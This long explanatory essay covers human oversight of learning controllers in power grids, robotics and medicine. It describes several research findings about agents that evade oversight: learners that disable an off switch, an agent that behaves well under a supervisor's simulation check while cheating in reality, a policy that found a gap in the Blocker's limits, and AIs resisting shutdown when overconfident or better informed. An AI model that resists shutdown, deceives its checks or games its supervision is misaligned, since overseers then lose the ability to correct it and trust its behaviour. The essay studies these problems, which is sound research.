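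Marot and colleagues tested this idea with simple alarm rules. One rule sent an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios when paired with an agent that never acted, but in only 10 with a capable agent. Adding a check on the effect of losing another line raised the numbers to 21 and 13. A capable agent solves the easy problems, so its remaining failures are harder to predict. Similarly, in the dosing example, removing the obvious errors left doctors with ones they could rarely spot.

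The competition showed that agents can ration their alarms, but it did not test whether the alarms help operators. No operator took part, and the alarms had no effect on the grid. A timely warning earned the same score whether or not a person could have prevented the blackout, so the competition rewarded agents for predicting failure. Zhang and colleagues found that predicting failure is a poor guide to when help is worthwhile. An agent that gave a perfect warning before a blackout earned as many alarm points as one that survived the week, although the blackout lowered its operating score. Marot and colleagues looked for agents that failed on purpose to collect these points and found none.

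### Later work on grids

The 2022 competition moved to a grid that is harder to run. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) explains that the competition's scenarios reflect RTE's plans for a zero-carbon electricity system, which relies mostly on nuclear and renewable power. In the 2023 edition, agents sent alerts about individual lines, according to the documentation of Grid2Op, the simulator behind the competitions. An agent flagged a line if it predicted that it could not keep the grid running without that line. These alerts suit sudden failures better than the 2021 alarms, because an operator can prepare for the loss of a line without knowing when it will happen.

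Other researchers have studied when the controller should act at all. In *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard tests, the learned policy acts only when the load on a line exceeds a safety threshold. Below the threshold, fixed rules leave the grid alone or return it to its original layout, as human operators typically do. The controller in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) also uses its learned policy only when the grid is near its limits. This leaves people with fewer learned decisions to oversee. But line load is another measure of risk, so it does not show whether a person would do better than the policy.

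Learning may also contribute less to these controllers than their scores suggest. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller for a simulated grid with 186 lines, which ranked among the top five entries on a current benchmark. A learned module that proposed actions did not detectably improve the score. A learned value function only matched a hand-designed ranking of actions, and a policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. These results apply only to the models tested, but a grid company would lose little performance on this benchmark by choosing hand-designed rules that its operators could read.

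In real control rooms, people still make the decisions, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues say the use of AI tools there is still at an early stage.

### A guarantee for an agent that asks

An agent can provably stay safe while asking for help less and less often, but only under strong assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must avoid catastrophe, defined as irreparable harm. The agent cannot rely on trial and error, because a single mistake could be irreparable. At each step, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do.

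They first prove that the task is impossible in general. Suppose the right action depends on one reading, whose range divides into many narrow bands, each with its own right action. An agent that asks in one band learns nothing about the others, so if it rarely asks, it must guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps the risks add up to an almost certain catastrophe, even if the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

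The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn, which rules out endless unrelated bands. The proof also needs these assumptions:

- The mentor is always available and follows a fixed policy.
- What the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.
- The agent can measure how similar two situations are.

The agent keeps a learned estimate of the mentor's policy and follows it in familiar situations. It asks the mentor for help when the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its estimate. Learning keeps its mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps the risk from each mistake small. As the time period grows, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share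 of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also earn reward. *Regret* in their paper is the total reward the mentor would have earned minus what the agent earned. If *n* numbers describe a situation, both regret and the number of requests over *T* steps grow no faster than roughly

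$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

With one number, the exponent is 3/4. When the number of steps grows sixteenfold, the number of requests needed grows only eightfold, and the average regret per step halves.

The guarantee becomes very weak as *n*, the count of numbers needed to describe the situation, grows. Ignoring constant factors, with one number the limit on requests falls to one step in ten after 10,000 steps, or 35 days at five minutes per step. With two numbers this takes a million steps, or nine and a half years, and with ten it takes 10²² steps, far longer than the age of the universe. Describing a real grid takes hundreds of numbers. These are upper limits, so an agent might need much less help in practice. Plaut and colleagues expect that past records would improve the limits considerably, but they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Their proof shows that an agent can in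 principle achieve high reward with less and less supervision, but it gives a grid company no reason to expect this within an operator's career.

This agent asks for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar, although uncertainty alone was a poor reason to ask in the earlier examples. Unlike a frozen policy, the agent learns from each answer and can use it again, so asking may be worthwhile even if it does not improve the current decision.

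Requests for help can decline much faster if new situations resemble old ones. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that sorts questions into categories and asks an expert only about questions outside the regions it has already mapped. If one number describes each question and the questions come at random from a fixed source, the upper limit on the total penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, so it only doubles between 10,000 questions and 100 million. But if an opponent chooses the questions, any program must either ask almost every time or keep making mistakes at a constant rate. On a power grid, ordinary changes in demand are closer to the random case, while a deliberate attack is closer to the case with an opponent.

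*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes another agent with a guarantee. The agent hands control to a mentor the first time a catastrophic event with a simple description occurs, but no computer could run it exactly as defined.

### Experts who are busy

The mentor in these proofs answers at once, but a real expert may be busy. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, analyze a setting in which a language model can pass questions to experts, who always answer correctly but may have a queue. The best policy asks less often as the queue grows, because each new request lengthens the wait.

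In the experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a request, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts had a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round. Given these figures, the best rule for the final round is that the program should ask if it is less than 69% likely to be right when no questions are waiting. When seven are waiting, it should ask only if it is less than 9% likely to be right.

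Similarly, an alarm worth sending to a grid operator on a quiet night may not be worth sending during a storm. The 2021 attention budget limited the number of alarms, but each one used 1 unit whether or not the operator was already busy.

In Saketos and colleagues' model, the program gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if it asks. If it wrongly estimates that it is reliable on some type of question, it stops asking and never gets the feedback that would correct the error. Their algorithm prevents this by assuming the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so it asks more often at the start.

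The precaution matters because a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. On medical exam questions, when all 20 of a model's attempts gave the same answer, one model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. A method that treated this agreement as a reliable measure of accuracy had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method. On mathematics questions, where agreement predicted accuracy better, the same method often did about as well as the researchers' main algorithm.

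Experts also differ in skill, and they get tired. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) proposes a way to learn who is good at which tasks while respecting each expert's long-run capacity. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), a person's accuracy depends on how much work they have already done, and the system keeps their workload between an upper and a lower limit. A lower limit may be useful even when attention is scarce, because people who rarely get requests may lose the ability to answer them.

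### Whether people can still respond

Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate, including taking over when the system fails. Operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill to do so. When they have to take over, something unusual has probably happened, so they need more skill than usual and time to work out what is going on. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

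Rationing alarms makes this worse. At the competition winner's rate of 0.63 alarms a day, ten operators taking turns would each receive an alarm about once every 16 days. An operator who no longer understands the grid would still have the authority to act but not the knowledge that effective oversight requires.

Marot and colleagues mention the related *out-of-the-loop* effect, in which operators stop following the grid closely and don't know what is wrong, or where, when they have to step in. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), people who relied on an automated navigation system understood the situation less well, which was associated with slower decisions after the system failed. People who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. A tool like GridOptions, which gives operators several plans to choose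 from, may therefore keep them better prepared than a controller that involves them only when it sends an alarm.

Operators can also become complacent and stop checking a system that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* that people missed more failures of an automated system when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Deferral is supposed to make constant checking unnecessary, but a policy that is confidently wrong sends no alarm, and an operator who has learned to wait for alarms may not notice the mistake.

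Recent evidence that skills decline comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% during the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

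The decline is consistent with a loss of skill, but the study does not prove that AI caused it. The study compared different patients in different months and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before. A loss of skill that outweighed the AI's help could explain this, but so could a heavier workload or healthier patients. The study also can't show how long the decline lasts or whether practice reverses it.

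Spotting growths on a screen also differs from working out how to reroute power, so airline pilots may be a closer comparison. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Grid operators' work consists almost entirely of mental tasks.

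A grid company can keep its operators in practice by having them run the grid themselves on some shifts, or by rehearsing emergencies in a simulator. Manual shifts may reduce efficiency, and a simulator can only include failures that someone has thought of. Suppose a grid has two valid blackout warnings a year, a blackout costs $20 million, and practice raises an operator's chance of preventing one from 40% to 60%. Practice would then save an average of $8 million a year, enough to pay for many simulator sessions.

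## How human intervention changes what a policy learns

When a person overrides a policy that is still learning, the override also enters its training data and can change how it behaves later. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it receives no reward. This lowers the average reward for fetching to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners set a higher reward for fetching because it mattered more. A more capable learner might instead learn to disable the shutdown button.

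### Q-learning and Sarsa

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training do not change the policy it ends up with. In the long run, it must act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in this respect because of a single term. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and reaching state *s′*, they update the action value as follows:

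$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the value of the action *a′* that the robot takes next, even if a person forced it.

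Suppose a delivery robot can take a harbour route that pays 10 or an inland route that pays 7. On half of the harbour trips, a supervisor at a gate turns the robot back, and it earns 0. Ignoring discounting, the two algorithms learn these values:

| | Sarsa | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing at the gate | 10 | 10 |
| Value of turning back at the gate | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the harbour route | 5 | 10 |
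| Value of the inland route | 7 | 7 |
| Route it settles on | Inland | Harbour |
| Average earnings per trip | 7 | 5 |

Because Q-learning ignores the supervisor's stops when it learns, its robot earns 2 units less per trip than it would inland for as long as the stops continue. It would lose nothing if the supervisor stopped fewer than 30% of the harbour trips, because that route would then still pay more than 7 on average. If the stops end, the Q-learning robot immediately earns 10 per trip, while the Sarsa robot stays inland until it has tried the harbour route often enough to learn that it now pays more.

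The behaviour people would prefer depends on why the supervisor stops the robot. If the cause is a week of roadworks, the stops shouldn't change which route the robot learns to prefer. If the harbour road is dangerous for pedestrians, the robot should learn to take another route. Q-learning will never learn this from the stops alone, so someone would have to change the reward or set an operating limit.

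The argument for accepting this drawback is that Sarsa favours any way of avoiding the stops, including bad ones. If a track behind the gatehouse, out of the supervisor's sight, gave a reward of 9, Sarsa would learn to take it instead of the inland route, whereas Q-learning would keep to the harbour route.

Orseau and Armstrong also repair Sarsa. In their version, Safe Sarsa, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the person forced. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are both safely interruptible, but the proof assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover cases where the robot can do irreparable damage. The proof also requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state. Interruptions could prevent this, so early in training pressing the button must sometimes have no effect, and the chance that it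 works can rise towards certainty only gradually. That may be tolerable for a box-sorting robot, but it would not be in a chemical plant. They left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly without learning action values.

### Why the records matter

The Q-learning result also depends on how engineers record a stop. In the example, they record that the robot turned back and earned 0. If they instead recorded that it continued and earned 0, Q-learning would also average 10 and 0 and switch to the inland route.

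Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied this question for any change made to an action after the policy chooses it and before it is executed. They proved that Q-learning ignores all such changes if the records contain the executed action. Ignoring a change is useful when it comes from a supervisor but harmful when it comes from damage to the robot. In one small simulated world, a robot could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. In another, it could disable its off switch. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa like Orseau and Armstrong's did not disable the switch, but they drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies, a method that tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that earn the most reward, avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An engineer can train a robot to avoid the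 whisky and leave the switch on by recording damage as a result of the robot's action and supervision as a replaced action.

In a third test, the reward had a flaw that the robot could exploit. The robot chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. In the simulation, the reward was 0 for doing the task as intended and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, the rewards were 2 and 3. If the robot chose reality, a supervisor first checked how its policy behaved in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the robot received −3.

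| Learning method | What it learned to do | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and the modified Sarsa | Choose reality and cheat everywhere | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Choose the simulation and cheat there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Choose reality, behave well in the simulation and cheat in reality | 3 |

The method that earned the most reward also deceived the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning's result arguably preferable, even though it earned the least, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious. I think that is right for testing before deployment, where a low score does no harm. In a working plant, though, a controller that its supervisor keeps aborting would be of little use.

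### The off-switch game

A system that ignores interruptions does not learn anything from them about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed a design in which accepting correction raises the system's own expected return. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the person, who knows *U* but can't write it down for the robot. The robot tries to maximise the person's benefit but has only probabilities for *U*. Switching off is worth 0. Waiting is better than the robot's next best choice by

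$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_H(U)\,U\right]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where π_H(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately earns 2 on average. Waiting for the person to decide earns an average of 6 if the person is always right and 4 if they are right 80% of the time. If they are right less than 60% of the time, acting immediately is better. So when the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting is better only if the person is right more often than the robot would be alone.

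Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot should wait for a person's decision instead of acting, for any beliefs the robot holds and any kind of human error. It should wait if the expected harm the person prevents exceeds the expected benefit lost when they stop good actions. This is the break-even condition for a doctor's veto without the cost of review. A robot that gives an action a 95% chance of being worth 10 and a 5% chance of being worth −100 should wait even for a person who is right only two thirds of the time.

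The robot therefore gains from accepting correction if it is uncertain about the goal and the person is reliable enough. It gains nothing if it is already certain, even when the person is a perfect judge, or if the person's decisions are unrelated to *U*. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

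A cooling controller with a fixed energy reward is like the robot in the off-switch game that is certain of its objective, because it treats the reward as the whole goal. It may be very uncertain in its predictions about the effects of warmer water, but it does not represent any uncertainty about whether the manager wants to save energy. The off-switch game is therefore a proposal for building systems differently, and we can learn little from it about how such controllers behave now.

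### Objections to relying on uncertainty

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an overconfident robot has less reason to defer. It also reports Carey's argument that a robot with a wrong model of people's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework. Suppose the robot puts the chance that its action is good at 99% when the true chance is 60%. It will act immediately and earn 2 on average, although waiting for a person who is right 90% of the time would earn 5.

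*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that developers should not build AI systems on learning models that don't account for uncertainty. This advice is sensible but doesn't address Carey's argument, because a system can represent uncertainty and still get the probabilities wrong.

The person may also lose their advantage. A robot that can learn what people want from another source has less reason to keep the switch working. *The Veto Variable* says Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this problem themselves. If the robot has information the person lacks, it may expect the person to stop good actions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead a robot to resist shutdown even when it shares the person's goals. A grid controller that reads thousands of sensors would often have information the person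 lacks.

One reply is to reward deference directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of rewards that guarantees deference in a version of the game where the robot and the person observe different things. This kind of framework ranks some goals strictly above others and, according to *The Oversight Game*, does not require the robot to be uncertain about what people want. Deference then no longer depends on the robot's estimate of the person, but the robot also accepts mistaken stops, including ones it could have predicted.

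A designer can reduce the performance lost to human intervention by limiting who may stop the robot and when. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because people may want different shutdown behaviour in different situations. A self-driving car could then obey a parent's request to stop but not a toddler's. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements. People must be able to turn the system off safely, the system must neither block nor force its own shutdown, and it must pursue its objectives effectively the rest of the time. The third requirement matters because a machine that never does anything useful could satisfy the first two.

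### Learning to imitate a supervisor

Interventions can also be the main source of training data. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to train programs to play three Atari games without a single catastrophe, which they defined separately for each game. In Pong, for example, it was a catastrophe for the paddle to go near the bottom of the screen. A person watched each program for the first four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action. The researchers then trained a second neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the rest of the training.

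In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe, while programs without any oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. Programs that were penalised for catastrophes but not blocked never stopped causing them. The programs with a Blocker learned faster and scored much better than the penalised ones, so oversight improved performance in these games.

Oversight worked less well in the third game, Road Runner. Losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but a player who died at the right moment could repeat that level and collect more points than on the next one. An early version of the Blocker stopped the program from doing this in the usual way. After 16 million frames, the program learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, which the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes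 in the Blocker's training data, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20. The final rate was one death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight.

The method also becomes more expensive as the program gets safer, because the Blocker needs examples of catastrophes. The time a person must spend watching is

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

where *t* is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and *N* is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. At that rate, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts. Saunders and colleagues suggest deliberately seeking out catastrophes early in training. A simulator could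 supply them for a power grid, but a hospital can't give patients dangerous doses to collect examples.

### Robots that learn from takeovers

Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to a robot arm in *SHaRe-RL*, training it to insert industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2–0.4 mm. An operator watched it practise and could take over at any time by holding down a button and steering with a hand-held controller. The robot learned from the operator's movements as well as its own.

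After three hours of training, the robot succeeded in all of its test insertions and took 3.5 seconds on average. A human expert steering the arm needed 4.5 seconds. Without human takeovers during training, the robot succeeded only 45% of the time. A policy trained only to imitate people reached 80% and took 7.4 seconds. The operators tended to align the connector along one direction at a time, while the reinforcement learning policy learned to align it along several at once. Each figure comes from only two training runs, but the differences are large. By the end of training, the operator no longer needed to take over, so human intervention improved the final policy without slowing it down.

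Methods differ in what they learn from a takeover:

| Approach | What the robot learns from a takeover | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, as in HG-DAgger | To copy the person's actions | The person's actions are poor |
| Shared experience, as in HIL-SERL | What the person's actions led to, judged by the task reward | The robot has too little time to learn from a rare reward |
| Negative reward, as in RLIF | To avoid what it was doing when the person took over | The person takes over for no good reason |

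RLIF trains the robot to avoid takeovers, which is what safe interruptibility tries to prevent. This makes sense if people take over because the robot has made a mistake. The robot can then learn from a person who recognises failure but can't demonstrate success. But suppose one grip succeeds 90% of the time and looks so precarious that the operator interrupts half the attempts, while another succeeds 70% of the time and looks safe. A robot that learns only from takeovers will choose the less reliable grip. These false overrides do lasting harm, because the robot keeps avoiding the better grip even when the operator is no longer supervising it.

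A robot that avoids takeovers could also learn to hide its mistakes. A robot arm in full view of its operator has little opportunity to do this, but software that writes its own status reports might have more.

### How good the corrections are

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (November 2026) reported how people intervene in practice. Eight operators, all familiar with steering robots, each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The researchers separately trained an expert policy for each task and used its value function to judge both the robot's actions and the operators' corrections.

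The human action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of whole takeovers left the robot further from its goal than when the person stepped in. Operators also chose worse actions when correcting the robot than when demonstrating the task from the start. A typical correction implied a path to the goal 3.16 times as long as the best available action did, compared with 1.91 times for a demonstration.

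The value function may underrate human actions. Some tasks have several good solutions, and an operator who approaches an object from the left may score badly if the expert policy learned to approach from the right. The control device also allowed only simple movements. If people used the same device for corrections and demonstrations, this limit can't explain why the corrections were worse, but correcting a robot that is already in an awkward position is probably harder than starting from the beginning.

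The operators mostly intervened when progress stalled. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, so the operators were reacting to the last several actions together. This is a problem for methods like RLIF, which may penalize a reasonable action because it came just before a takeover, although learning will spread some of the penalty back to earlier actions.

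Even mediocre corrections can help a robot that is stuck, because they show it situations it would rarely reach alone. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore give the robot a small bonus for the person's actions, which encourages it to explore in that direction without requiring it to copy the person. They keep the bonus out of the value estimates for earlier states. Otherwise the robot would learn that getting into trouble is valuable because someone will help. In a small test without this precaution, the bonus spread to every state the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck.

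On physical robots, the method achieved success rates 10 to 50% higher than the alternatives with almost 30% less human effort. In one task, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts with the new method and never with the best alternative. The operator took over 17 times while training the new method, compared with 36 times for the alternative. One person supervised the three single-arm tasks on physical robots, so the results might differ with another operator.

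### Fewer takeovers and total effort

Other systems replace most human takeovers with automatic ones. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to detect when a robot has stopped making progress and steer it back towards a promising position. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) added a controller that learns when to let the robot continue, when to guide it back towards a demonstrated path and when to run a task-specific program. Each paper tested its system on five real tasks.

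| Test | Method | Training steps under human control | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | HIL-SERL | 34.3% | 81% |
| June 2026 | HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 14.6% | 88% |
| October 2026 | HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| October 2026 | UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| October 2026 | UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

HIL-SERL needed human control for 34% of steps in one test and 54% in the other, so these rates depend heavily on the tasks and perhaps on the operator, and comparing them is meaningful only within a test. In both tests, the newest system needed far less human control and succeeded slightly more often.

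However, the 0.77% overstates how quickly the robots became independent. Under UniIntervene++, a person or an automatic helper was in control for 56.04% of training steps, and nearly all of that help was automatic. When Lin and colleagues removed the task-specific program, the robot failed every test on the two tasks they tried.

The percentages also exclude the time people spend watching. In a 100-minute training run, an operator using HIL-SERL, at 54%, would steer for 54 minutes and watch for 46. An operator using UniIntervene++ would steer for less than a minute and watch for the rest. Both runs would occupy one person for the full 100 minutes, because Lin and colleagues still keep someone ready to take over for safety.

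Automatic help saves the operator time if they can leave the room or supervise several robots. One person watching four robots would spend 25 minutes on each, but two robots might need help at once, and the operator would follow each one less closely. Preparing the automatic help also takes time. If an engineer spends eight hours on it and it frees an operator for 90 minutes of each run, the total time saved exceeds the preparation time on the sixth run. The preparation would soon be worthwhile for a factory that retrains its robot every week, but not for a laboratory that trains it once.

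Takeovers of the connector-inserting robot, for example, fell to zero, but people had already recorded 20 demonstrations and designed the sequence of movements around the insertion. Stranghöner and colleagues still name the amount of human supervision as a key challenge for complex tasks. A company deciding whether a system saves labour should count the hours people spend on it, including preparation, watching and resetting the equipment, rather than just the takeovers.

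### Reviewing a policy that will change

Even a thorough review before use may not reveal how a policy will behave if it keeps learning. After a program trained by Saunders and colleagues had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. Catastrophes had become so rare in its experience that it periodically lost what it had learned about how bad they were. When the researchers stopped the learning and removed random variation from its choices, it no longer attempted any. A reviewer who tested the program when the probability was low would have approved it, but that approval would have been sound only if learning had stopped.

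Physical equipment is another reason for caution. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that restoring an earlier version of a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has broken. Grippers wear out and calibration drifts, so even a frozen policy can become unsuitable. They also cite evidence that more practice often brings only modest gains and can make a robot worse.

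A single review can quickly lose its value when the policy keeps updating. If each nightly update has a 0.5% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one is 14% after 30 days and 84% after a year. Automatic tests that catch nine out of ten of these faults before an update takes effect would cut those chances to 1.5% and 17%. A company that reviews a learning policy once should therefore put much of that effort into the tests that every later version must pass.

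Stopping the learning would avoid the problem, but it can sacrifice large improvements. The saving from Google's cooling system grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. If learning caused all of that growth, freezing the system at launch would have left the saving about 18 percentage points lower by the end. With monthly releases of a reviewed version, the running version would have been about two weeks out of date on average. At that rate of improvement, the delay would have lowered the saving by about one percentage point, plus a little more for the time each review takes.

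Operating limits keep more of their value because they stay the same while the policy changes. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe when the researchers used it with other programs, including one they had trained to seek catastrophes out. But in Road Runner, a policy found a gap in its limits long after they seemed to work. A reviewer should test limits against a policy trained to break them, as well as the one that will run.

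The review should also cover how the policy will learn from overrides, since staff can change the policy's behavior without meaning to. When nurses made large changes to the doses recommended by insulin software, only 14 of 147 changes were justified. That software did not learn from the changes. If it had treated each one as a negative reward, more than nine out of ten of those rewards would have been wrong, and even patients whose nurses never overrode the software would have received worse recommendations. A hospital could prevent this by having a specialist check the overrides before the policy trains on them. Checking 147 overrides at a few minutes each would take about a day.
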